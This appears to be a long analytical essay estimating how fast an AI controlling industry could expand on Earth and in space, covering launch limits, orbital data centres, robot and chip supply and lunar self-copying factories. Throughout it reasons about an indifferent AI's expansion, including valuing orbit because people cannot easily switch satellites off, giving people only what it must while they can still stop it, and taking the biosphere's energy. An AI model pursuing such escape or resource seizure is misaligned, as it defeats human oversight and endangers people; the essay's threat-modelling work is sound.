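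Launch capacity limits what an AI could send to space as much as price does. About 2,770 tonnes were launched worldwide in the year to June 2026, based on the sum of four quarterly reports by the consultancy BryceTech, from *Bryce Briefing 2025 Q3* (2025) to *Bryce Briefing 2026 Q2* (2026). The world's steelworks produce that much steel in less than a minute. SpaceX accounts for more than 80% of the launched mass, so an AI that wanted to send up much more would first have to expand that company's rocket factories.

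Leaving Earth also slows growth. If machines on Earth can double their number in about a year, as Forethought and Binder estimate, then a machine that spends a year in transit or waiting for a power supply could have added a second machine by staying on Earth.

### Data centres in orbit

A data centre is about the best candidate for an early move to orbit. Its chips are very valuable for their weight, and its product is data, which costs little to send down. A steelworks would have to launch its ore from Earth or wait for mines on the Moon. If orbit is only roughly competitive with Earth for data centres, it is much less competitive for most other industries.

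Forethought compared the cost of building one gigawatt of AI computing and running it for five years, in three versions on the ground and three in orbit. The computing hardware cost $25.6 billion in all six. Forethought spread the other building costs over 20 years on the ground but over only five in orbit, the working life of a Starlink satellite.

| Version | Cost over five years (billions of dollars) |
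|---|---|
| Ground, power from the grid | 37.6 |
| Ground, own solar power with batteries | 42.5 |
| Ground, own solar power with gas backup | 36.8 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 |

Computing in orbit costs roughly the same as computing on the ground when launch costs about $100 per kilogram. That is a fifteenth of the $1,500 that Forethought takes as today's cost, and about a thirty-fourth of the cost implied by Falcon 9's list price. The two cheaper orbital versions also assume lighter hardware. Even the cheapest costs only 18% less than the best version on the ground, because computing hardware makes up most of the cost in both places. An AI with free use of every launch pad would still need chips, which are made in plants on Earth.

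Sunlight is orbit's main advantage. Forethought's satellites would follow the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. A panel there receives 1,361 watts per square metre about 95% of the time. At a good desert site it would receive about 1,000 at best, and night, weather and low sun would reduce the average to around 30% of that. Forethought estimates that the same panel would produce three to five times as much energy in orbit. A satellite also wouldn't need the large batteries that a solar-powered data centre on the ground needs at night. But radiation wears out cheap silicon cells, by 8% a year in Forethought's model, so each satellite would have to start with about 50% more panels than it needed.

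A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, because a vacuum carries none away, so cooling is often seen as a fatal flaw. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so warm radiators shed much more heat than cool ones. Forethought calculated that a two-sided panel would shed a net 633 watts per square metre at 20°C and 866 at 40°C. Shedding a gigawatt at 20°C would take about 1.6 square kilometres of panel. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, and Forethought thinks carbon-fibre ones could shed 175 to 360. Nobody has flown such radiators on this scale, but if they work, they would account for only 2 to 5% of the total cost. Critics pointed out that the calculation undercounted the infrared arriving from Earth. Correcting this lowers the 633 watts to about 522 and adds roughly 1% to the total cost.

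Chip failures are a bigger problem. Technicians can replace a dead processor on Earth but not in orbit, where the panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Forethought assumed that 9% of the chips would fail each year, the rate Bader gives for GPUs on Earth, and added 38% to the cost of all the other hardware to make up for five years of losses. The real rate in orbit could be higher or lower. Satellites also exchange data far more slowly than servers in one building, so they are better suited to answering users' requests than to training large models.

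Forethought concluded that orbital data centres probably won't make up a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but could account for much or even most of the new capacity during the 2030s. In its slow scenario, about 4 gigawatts are launched during 2031, when data centres on the ground may already have added 100. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030. Both scenarios assume that no AI transforms the economy in the meantime. An expanding AI could build rockets faster than people do, but it could also build power plants faster, and it is hard to say whether this would increase capacity more in space or on Earth.

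Critics consider the study too favourable to orbital data centres. A data centre on the ground can keep using five-year-old chips, as Google does with even older ones, while a satellite has to come down when its working life ends. The study allows about $4 per watt for propulsion, guidance, laser links and assembly, perhaps a hundredth of what suppliers charge now. Its fast scenario needs more than 10,000 launches in 2028, about 60 times SpaceX's record for a year. These objections suggest that launch would have to cost less than $100 per kilogram for orbital data centres to match the cost of those on the ground. However, if robots could replace chips in orbit, the radiators and frames could stay up for decades, and an AI able to run whole industries would probably have such robots.

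### What companies have launched so far

Orbital computing has moved from proposals to small experiments. On 1 October 2026, Google and the satellite company Planet Labs launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of Google's AI chips, according to Maxwell's *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (2026). It will send simple requests to Google's Gemini model while researchers monitor how the chips hold up. Newcomer's *The New Space Race* reports that the same rocket carried a satellite from the start-up Cowboy Space to test beaming solar power to Earth by laser. Cowboy also plans its own rocket, which would carry five racks of Nvidia processors. Another start-up, Starcloud, put one Nvidia chip in orbit in 2025.

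The US communications regulator has given SpaceX permission for up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. Elon Musk expects the first launches by the end of June 2027 and very large numbers in 2029, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Starmind*. Wall (2026) notes in *The heart of Starmind* that SpaceX is aiming for 30 Starship launches a day by 2030, or nearly 11,000 a year. Its record, set in 2025, is 165 orbital flights in a year.

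Each Starmind satellite would have a power of 250 kilowatts, so a million would total 250 gigawatts, a little over 1% of the world's present energy supply. Forethought's slow scenario implies that a gigawatt of orbital computing weighs about 41,000 tonnes, nearly 15 times the mass of everything launched in the year to June 2026. If Starmind weighed as much per gigawatt and its satellites lasted five years, 30 launches a day carrying 100 tonnes each could sustain only about 130 gigawatts. SpaceX may well build lighter satellites or bigger rockets, but it would still have to make millions of tonnes of equipment on Earth.

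SpaceX has as strong a commercial reason as any company to prefer orbit, but it is building on Earth first. In its prospectus it describes its AI computing as "starting on Earth with the goal of extending to space". In the first quarter of 2026 it invested $7.7 billion in its AI business, whose data centres are in and around Memphis, and about $1.1 billion in its rocket and spacecraft business.

### The case for leaving early

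Many of the costs of sending people into space would not apply to AI. Centauri Dreams' *Robotic Asteroid Mining* (2017) argues that robotic missions are much cheaper because machines need no life support, and that autonomous machines might transform the solar system quickly. A scenario on Elon University's website adds that robots can work in weightlessness, that engineers can shield them from radiation, and that nobody in the asteroid belt enforces rules on pollution, noise or safety. If the seed equipment could be small, the AI would pay for one expensive launch and get the rest of its industry almost free.

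Earth may also become a worse place to build as the AI grows. In many parts of the United States, a new data centre can wait up to five years for a grid connection. Forethought cites an industry estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025. Building more sites on the ground uses up land and goodwill, whereas launches get cheaper as more rocket factories are built. An AI that people could still stop might also value orbit because people can't easily reach a satellite to switch it off. An expert in the World Economic Forum's *Billionaire investors like Jeff Bezos are deadly serious about space mining* (2019) says the solar system could support industry a billion times the size of Earth's.

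Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued for years that AIs will mostly move into space. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he told the AI for Good summit that AIs would realise "most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere". Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports that in 2016 he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050.

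Schmidhuber is right about where the resources are, but his date looks very optimistic. Going from one factory to a trillion takes about 40 doublings. If the first began work in the asteroid belt in 2030, the number would have to double every six months for 20 years, about twice as fast as Forethought and Binder's estimate for Earth. His forecast also starts from Earth, so the first of those factories would have to come from here. In a passage recorded in organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's*, he describes AIs spreading "from the biosphere, throughout the solar system", and then to the galaxy.

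Building in space would only partly free an AI from permits and neighbours. Rockets take off from Earth, and Forethought notes that American regulators have so far approved only 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of orbital computing. Starmind has already drawn objections from astronomers, who fear for their observations, and from Amazon and the satellite operator Viasat, which worry about debris and crowded orbits. Satellites are also easy to see and to shoot down. Once an AI had secure control of Earth, it could build wherever costs were lowest without anyone's permission, so it would no longer have this reason to leave.

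The case for space is most convincing in the long run. As launch gets cheaper and good sites on Earth fill up, orbit should become the better place for more and more of the AI's computing. Mining and heavy industry would follow once they could use materials from the Moon or asteroids. But all of this depends on rockets and factories that the AI would first have to build on Earth.

### An AI can take both

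Even an AI that preferred resources in space might still take Earth's. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that an indifferent AI gains by taking the living world's energy if it gets more energy than it uses in taking it. He is answering the objection that Earth has so little energy, compared with the rest of the universe, that an AI would mine asteroids instead. The AI would still gain from taking the living world's energy, however much it also took from the Sun.

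Soares's rule needs an amendment for a time when machines are scarce. A robot that is felling trees can't also be assembling solar panels, so an AI short of robots would start with the resources that yielded the most for the robots' work. It would leave the poorer ones until it had more machines than good places to use them. In the first years, the best places would mostly be on Earth anyway.

For example, Soares recalls, from an old calculation he hadn't rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. That is about 140 million joules per square metre of land, or about nine days of average sunlight.

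The biosphere stores 2 × 10²² joules, enough to supply the world's energy for about 35 years at today's rate, so it would be a large store of fuel for an AI at the start of its expansion. But this equals only two days of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, so the gain would be negligible for an AI that had covered much of the planet with solar panels. Even early on, panels would yield more energy than the wood they replaced. If a power station turned 35% of the wood's heat into electricity, a panel with 20% efficiency on the same square metre of land would produce as much in about two weeks and then keep producing for decades. The land under a forest would therefore be worth much more to the AI than the forest, which it might clear without burning the wood.

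Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies to Soares that the gain is too small to settle what an AI would do. He guesses that killing people would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and he calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error. Even a faint preference for people's survival could outweigh a gain that small. Soares answers that his argument covers only an AI that doesn't care at all, and he thinks even a little care would be very hard to build in.

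The two positions are compatible, since Christiano's point matters only if the AI cares at least slightly about people. But his fraction is a share of everything the AI could ever reach. In the first years, when it could reach little beyond Earth, leaving people their farmland or electricity could eliminate a large part of that year's growth.

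## How fast could industry run by machines grow on Earth?

If machines did all the work, industry could probably double in size every year or two with today's production methods. The first doubling would take longer, perhaps four or five years, because today's economy has too few factories that make machines for other factories. Better technology might eventually cut the doubling time to weeks. These are calculations about an economy that has never existed. Robot production currently doubles about every three years.

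### Two rough estimates

In the first of Forethought's three stages, before robots take over, AI directs human workers. Forethought guesses that real-time coaching could double what a worker produces and that better planning could triple what a firm produces. Office workers who move into manual jobs might double the workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output roughly tenfold.

The factor of three is probably too generous. It is the gap between top firms and average ones, and AI could not close all of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* attributes only about a third of the gap between good and bad factories to things AI could supply, such as better management and research, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement error.

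The gain, whatever its size, comes only once because there is a limit to how well people can work. Further growth requires machines that replace them. Forethought estimated in two ways how fast those machines could multiply.

One way is to compare factories with what they make. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of its buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would reproduce itself in

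1 / 0.48 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought then adjusts the figure to about a year or less. Robots would add costs and new factories would take time to build, but the machines could work day and night, and AI management might shorten the time by a factor of two to four.

The other way is to compare a robot's earnings with its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes that AI control would make it twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth

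$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

At a price of $100,000, the robot would earn enough in five months to buy a copy of itself. But that price includes only a small charge for the factory, because the factory's owner spreads the building cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each year's production would have to cover the cost of a new set of factories, and the charge would be ten times larger. With a doubling time of two years, the charge would be five times larger, but the robot would by then have earned $480,000, nearly five times its price. Forethought concludes that robots could earn enough to double their number in one to two years. It shortens this estimate to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

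Forethought rightly puts less weight on the robot estimate. The first robots could earn $240,000 a year because human wages would still set the price of labour. With a billion robots at work, labour would be cheap, and a robot's earnings would no longer show how quickly industry could build another. Forethought is also less sure of the one-year figure than its summary suggests, since its appendix ends by giving "on the order of a few years" for the first doublings.

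### How an economy could copy itself

Binder's method avoids wages by tracking which goods it takes to make other goods. The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from US government tables that divide the economy into 398 sectors. For each sector, Binder works out what it uses up per dollar of output, how much equipment and building space it needs, and how fast these wear out. Leaving exports aside, everything a sector makes then has one of four uses:

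output = goods used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment + consumption

Binder sets consumption to zero, so that everything left over after running costs and repairs becomes new capacity.

Suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output requires a dollar's worth of equipment, uses up 40 cents' worth of the product and wears out 5 cents' worth of equipment. That leaves 55 cents to spend on new equipment, so capacity grows at a rate of 0.55 a year.

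With 398 sectors, the mix matters as well, since extra steel is useless without machine tools to shape it. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix in which every sector grows at the same rate and that rate is as high as possible. If x lists the output of each sector, A the goods used up, D the replacements and B the equipment required, then the rate g satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

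This maximum is the *von Neumann growth rate*. In an economy growing at that rate, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%.

If labour cost nothing and factories ran around the clock as in wartime, the rate would be 0.85 a year. Binder then charges for the machines that replace people. A robot body costs $30,000 in the main case. For the computing, Binder uses an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations a second would match a human brain, which means that one server with eight GPUs could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. These costs lower the rate to 0.788 a year. The doubling time is

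ln 2 / 0.788 = 0.88 years

or between ten and eleven months.

Carlsmith's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, but moderate errors would have little effect on the doubling time, because robot manufacturing and data centres together make up about 2% of output in the fast-growing mix. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise to 18 months. Binder's results for other rich countries are similar, so the figure doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry.

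### Delays, ores and fuel

The doubling time of ten and a half months does not account for several things that would slow growth. Binder adds these to the model, some separately and some together.

| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing only | 0.79 | 11 |
| Waits of 6 months for buildings and about 1 for equipment | 0.66 | 13 |
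| Waits of 2 years for buildings and 6 months for equipment | 0.46 | 18 |
| Twice as much capital for all mining, oil and gas | 0.70 | 12 |
| Five times as much capital for oil and gas | 0.58 | 14 |
| All energy from nuclear power | 0.50 | 17 |
| All energy from solar power with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 |
| Doubled mining capital and the shorter waits together | 0.59 | 14 |
| The same, with part of output going to consumption | 0.32 | 26 |

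Construction time slows growth because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. Six months is a realistic wait for buildings, and may be too long. Tesla's Shanghai car plant took 168 days to build, and materials arrive throughout construction, so on average they sit idle for only about half that time.

Metals slow growth less than one might expect, although companies need more equipment to produce each tonne as they use up the best ores. The next table gives Binder's estimates of how many times as much mining equipment they would need per tonne in a larger economy.

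| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths (for dysprosium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Platinum metals (for iridium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for new equipment, so costlier metal ores would lower the growth rate by just 0.02 a year. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Dysprosium, which helps magnets keep their strength when hot, is harder to supply. It makes up a tiny share of rare-earth ore, so miners would have to dig up and discard large amounts of the other rare earths to get enough. The seabed could supply more metal. One zone of the Pacific holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel in loose lumps, roughly twice as much as companies could profitably mine on land today, although nobody mines it commercially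 yet.

These estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size, a little over three doublings. Covering all land with solar panels would take eight doublings. Binder separately calculated that a very light solar power system on that scale would contain about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, but known resources are about 1.5 billion. Tin would become scarce at about a sixth of the system's full size. An AI would have to find substitutes or mine poorer rock, and the cost of doing so is much less certain than the cost of the first few doublings.

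Oil would run short sooner than any major metal. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people have used nearly 1,600 billion barrels and can still recover about 1,500 billion. Building an economy five times as large with present methods would take at least 2,500 billion. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal would last longer, with severe harm to the climate.

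If an AI gave up fossil fuels, its industry would grow more slowly than Binder's combined figures suggest. Those figures account for the switch only by doubling the capital needed for mining, which lowers the annual growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Binder's separate calculation for solar power gives 0.45. If delays reduced that rate in the same proportion as they reduce the combined one, industry would double in about 22 months. Even that may be optimistic, because the solar calculation assumes four-hour batteries, which would run out long before sunrise. In a later article, Binder accepts that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

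Consumption makes the largest difference, and it is the easiest for an AI to avoid. The 26-month figure comes from a standard economic model in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. An indifferent AI would have no reason to weigh the two. It would supply people only with what it had to, because it still needed their work or because they could still stop it.

### Why the first doubling would be the slowest

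The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has plenty of shops, offices and houses but few machine-tool plants, so it would have to spend years building the industries it is short of before it could grow at that rate.

Binder first illustrates this with a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share of everyone else's output. Let g be the sector's growth rate, s the share of the wider economy's output invested in it, and k the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. If the rest of the economy stays the same size, total output doubles after

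t = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts this at about five years if the sector receives 13% of output, roughly the share the United States now invests in physical capital. At 0.1%, it takes about twelve years. An AI that controlled a thousandth of the economy would therefore take only about seven years longer than one that directed all US investment in physical capital.

A more detailed model covers 71 sectors and keeps people's consumption at today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Energy takes longest because it is a large industry and power plants need a lot of equipment relative to what they produce. With no construction delays and every plant running around the clock, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. With half-year delays and half of all output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes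 another 2.3. In the article, Binder estimates that later doublings would take 20 months each if half of output goes to people. Including the slower first two, the eight doublings needed to cover the land with solar panels would take about 17 years.

Taking over existing buildings and machines would speed up the first doubling by a few months at most, even though American businesses, households and governments own about $50 trillion of them. People need most of this capital for the goods they use, and some of it, such as housing, is of little use for making robots. This estimate assumes that living standards can't fall. An AI willing to let them fall could divert electricity, steel and building crews from the start, but Binder did not calculate how much time that would save.

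### Could doublings take weeks?

Industry could grow much faster without new inventions. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an automated economy could double every four to eight months if it redesigned production around robots. Factories would no longer need offices, canteens or payroll systems. They could also go back to older methods. A 1947 steel mill employed far more workers than a modern one for the same output but needed less machinery, a trade-off that would be worthwhile once robots made labour cheap.

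Machines could also be less durable. If industry doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years will wear out in an economy a billion times larger, where its output is negligible. It would be better to build a cheap machine quickly and replace it soon. This is one of the less certain parts of the estimate, since nobody has worked out how cheaply one could build each kind of equipment.

Construction delays take a larger share of growth as everything else gets faster. If capital reproduces at a rate a when there is no delay, a delay of τ years reduces the growth rate to the value of g that satisfies

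g = a × e^(−gτ)

A six-month delay lowers a growth rate of 0.79 by a quarter, to 0.59, and a rate of 2 by more than two fifths, to 1.13. Better machines alone can't make the doubling time much shorter than the time it takes to build a factory.

Smaller machines might get around this. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that a machine shop shrunk to a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, because most of its processes would run five times faster. The shop could grow at that size and later build full-sized machines. The commenter concedes that ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way, and the estimate is cruder than Binder's.

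Experience would also bring costs down. Forethought reports that across the whole economy, costs halve after production doubles about three times. Suppose that robots follow this pattern, so that their doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months, so nine doublings would take a little over five years. Forethought thinks this could continue until robots doubled in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats do. But the pattern comes from industries that had years between doublings to find out what went wrong. If robots doubled every month, there would be thousands of times as many before the first ones were a year old, and a fault that took a year to appear would be in all of them.

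Energy sets a firmer limit. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an industry that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 10% a day, even if nothing else limits it. Today's solar farms have a payback time of about a year. Most of their mass is there to help them survive 25 years of weather, and a rapidly growing industry doesn't need them to last that long.

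In the fourth part of the series, Binder designed a solar power system meant to last one year. The panels are a thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make and yields an average of 40 watts at a sunny site, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day. Adding batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line raises that time to 10.4 days for the whole system, and the lines and other electrical equipment account for most of the increase.

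The factories that make all this also take energy to build. In an industry that grows at a rate g per day, the average machine is only 1/g days old, so faster growth leaves each factory less time to justify the energy spent on it. Binder's estimates for the system with batteries and long power lines give

10.4g + 154g² = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across four designs, with delays of up to twelve days at each step of the supply chain, the shortest possible doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

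Binder makes a good case that energy wouldn't prevent very fast growth, but the calculation doesn't show that industry could grow that fast. The panels use a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. More importantly, robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film. If energy were free but other technology stayed the same, the growth rate in Binder's redesigned economy would rise only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. For industry as a whole to double every few weeks, an AI would have to redesign nearly every kind of machine as thoroughly as Binder redesigned the solar farm.

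### What robot makers manage today

Robot production is growing much more slowly than the rates in any of these estimates. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that production doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely between types of robot.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
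| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

City News Service counted nearly 25,000 humanoids for the first half of 2026, which fits the six-month trend well. But the trend starts from very few robots, and many of the buyers are researchers or companies seeking publicity, so Denain and Rivière consider the figures for the other types more reliable.

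The three-year average is a poor guide to how fast robots could multiply if they were good enough to replace people. Robotic arms take eight years to double because factories don't want more of them, and nobody is trying to build as many as possible. Production can grow much faster when a country makes that effort, as in wartime. American output of fighter planes was growing by a quarter each year before mobilisation and nearly tripled each year after it. Applying similar accelerations to robots, Denain and Rivière estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months for the established types. Those times, with people still doing the work, are close to Binder's estimates.

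Their study of supply chains gives more reason for caution. Almost every joint of a humanoid needs a precision gearbox, called a reducer, that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. Factories make about 3 million of one common type a year, and each humanoid needs six, so robot makers could build only 500,000 humanoids a year even if they bought every one. More dexterous hands could triple the number of gearboxes each robot needs. Cameras, batteries and bearings are no obstacle, since factories already make them in vast numbers.

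More gearbox factories would raise the limit, but a new one takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. If robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. These figures exclude any help from robots in building the factories.

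*The AI Industrial Explosion* has about 20 million robots at work four years after full automation, a roughly compatible figure. But Binder's method can miss shortages of single parts such as precision gearboxes. Even a table with 398 sectors, let alone 71, puts these gearboxes in the same category as many simpler products, and the model can expand the whole category at once. Such shortages probably wouldn't lower the long-run growth rate much, because an AI could build more gearbox plants, but they could easily make the start take a year or two longer.

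### The trouble with chips

Advanced chips could cause a much longer delay. Binder, replying to this objection online as djbinder, doubted that chips would hold growth back. He argued that they are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that industry could make up for long construction times by starting more plants. He added that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

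To keep up with an economy that doubled every year, chipmakers would always need about 15 times as much capacity under construction as in operation if each plant took four years to build. They might be able to afford this, since data centres make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fast-growing mix. But ASML, which makes the EUV machines, and its suppliers would have to grow at the same pace.

How much chips would limit growth depends on how much computing a robot needs. At Carlsmith's central estimate, 20 million robots working around the clock would need about 5 million of today's GPUs, some 50 times as many as the largest training jobs use. If robots needed a hundred times less computing, existing chips could run a large share of them, but if they needed a hundred times more, chips would be the main limit on growth for years. An AI could also run many robots on older types of chip, which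 can be made without EUV machines but use more electricity. Chips seem the most likely bottleneck to make the first few doublings take much longer than Binder's figures.

### Missing workers, rules and customers

Some jobs may still need people long after the rest are automated. Binder argues that people freed from other work could do them. If one task in 20 still needed people, the existing workforce could support 20 times today's production, and AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by the time production had grown that much.

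The reply's arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that people will move to wherever the remaining tasks are and agree to do them. It also implies that industry could double more than four times and still need people, and by the end it would need nearly all of them. An AI could therefore remain in the dependent stage through years of fast growth, and might own most of the world's machines while being unable to run them without human help.

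Governments could also forbid or slow the construction. Binder expects this to do little more than delay it, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and the first country to allow it would become vastly richer. This argument is persuasive for steel and solar panels, which many countries can make, but less so for advanced chips, because a handful of governments have authority over the companies needed to make them.

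Some economists also doubt that output can grow much faster than people's wish to consume it. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that people remain the final buyers of everything. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as happened to the developers of China's empty cities. The essay also points to Baumol's cost disease, in which whatever is hard to automate takes up a growing share of spending. Childminders' wages rise as televisions get cheaper, for example, so the economy measured in money grows more slowly than factory output. The author struggles to imagine the world economy ever growing by 30% a year for long, which would mean doubling every two to three years.

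These doubts are reasonable for an economy that serves consumers, but they are much weaker for an AI that wants the machines for its own use, because it doesn't need other buyers. Cost disease affects the money value of output, whereas Binder measures physical production, which can double even if childcare gets more expensive.

FAI's point about diminishing returns is harder to dismiss. Models of explosive growth usually assume that doubling capital doubles output. This means output is proportional to K^α, where K is capital and α equals 1. If α is even slightly below 1, growth eventually fades. Binder's model also assumes that α equals 1, apart from its adjustments for ores and fuel.

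But the slowdown may come too late to matter on Earth. If α is 0.9, each doubling of capital lowers the growth rate by about 7%, so after eight doublings industry would still be growing at 57% of its original rate. Diminishing returns would have to be much stronger to stop an AI well before it ran out of land. They might be, since good sites, clean water and rich ores are all limited, and no one has measured how much these limits together would slow growth in an economy hundreds of times larger than today's.

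Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that basic growth models predict acceleration once AI can do all human work. It treats the models as strong evidence but not proof, because something other than labour may also be limiting growth today. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is more sceptical and says that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

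Grilo is right about what the calculations can establish. Binder assumes full automation and finds the fastest growth that present methods allow. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes the usual forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation won't happen, and accepts that these predictions "may be right". Some of the doubt disappears for an AI that already directs industry and wants to expand, because neither weak demand nor a lack of interest would hold it back. But it would still need robots that can do the work, and it would have to invest nearly as well as the all-knowing planner in Binder's model, who never builds a factory in the wrong place or runs short of parts such as gearboxes.

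## What must be sent up before industry in space can grow on its own?

An industry in space could grow without Earth once it could make every part of its own machines from local material. Designers have proposed starting one with 12 to 100 tonnes of equipment landed on the Moon, a mass that a handful of Starship flights could lift into orbit. Nobody has built any of these designs, and they are least convincing about the parts that are hardest to make, such as chips and precision bearings. A lunar factory that couldn't make gearboxes would have to import them for as long as it kept growing, whereas a gearbox shortage on Earth might delay an AI's robots by a year or two.

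### Growth tied to launches

How fast an industry can grow from its seed depends on its closure, the share of its parts, by mass, that it makes locally. At closure c, it needs 1 − c tonnes from Earth for each tonne of new machinery, so

new machinery per year = mass landed per year / (1 − c)

*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (Metzger 2016) gives the example of 80% closure, at which a fifth of each new factory's mass comes from Earth. Suppose a 100-tonne factory on the Moon copies itself in a year, and the number of factories then doubles every year. The imports needed from Earth would grow from 20 tonnes in the first year to 10,240 tonnes in the tenth.

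Metzger estimates that landing a tonne near the Moon's poles requires launching about four tonnes to low Earth orbit, because the vehicle needs propellant for the rest of the trip. At that ratio, the 2,770 tonnes launched worldwide in the year to June 2026 would have put roughly 690 tonnes on the Moon. The table shows what 690 tonnes would cover.

| Closure | Imports per 100-tonne factory (tonnes) | New machinery per year from 690 tonnes of imports (tonnes) | First year in which imports run short |
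|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 3,500 | 7th |
| 90% | 10 | 6,900 | 8th |
| 96% | 4 | 17,000 | 9th |
| 99% | 1 | 69,000 | 11th |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 690,000 | 14th |

Cutting imports to a tenth allows only about three more doublings. If SpaceX reached its goal of 30 launches a day, the supply would be about 400 times larger, but that would allow only eight or nine more doublings. After that, the industry could grow only as fast as the rocket fleet.

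An AI might accept this dependence on Earth at first, since launching only 20 tonnes would give it a 100-tonne factory. But the lunar industry would stop growing if it lost the launch pads, however large it had become.

### NASA's self-copying factory

The best-known design for a seed came out of a NASA summer study in 1980. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace it to a NASA working group that met the year before and imagined making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-tonne factory that made only cells would need 6,000 years, but one that made more factories first would need less than 20. The leaders of the summer study thought self-copying machines too controversial and planned to avoid them. NASA's head, Robert Frosch, visited in the third week and insisted that the study include them, so four participants formed their own team.

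NASA published the team's work as *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), and the chapter is also available from the National Space Society as *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982). The factory is a disc 120 metres across. Five robots pave the ground with slabs of melted rock, and others dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the edge. Chemical plants separate the soil into metals, glass-like materials and gases. Casting machines and lasers turn these into parts, which robots assemble into more machines. A roof of solar cells covers the factory and spreads outwards as it grows.

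The team chose a seed of 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much, and partly because some equipment works badly if it is any smaller. The type of chemical plant they wanted, for example, has to weigh about a tonne. Their estimates for each section of the factory added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, with a power demand of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts (nominally 1.7). The section that makes the parts could weigh from 0.14 to 20 tonnes. That section matters most for closure, but nobody had designed it in detail, so the 100-tonne total is a rough guess.

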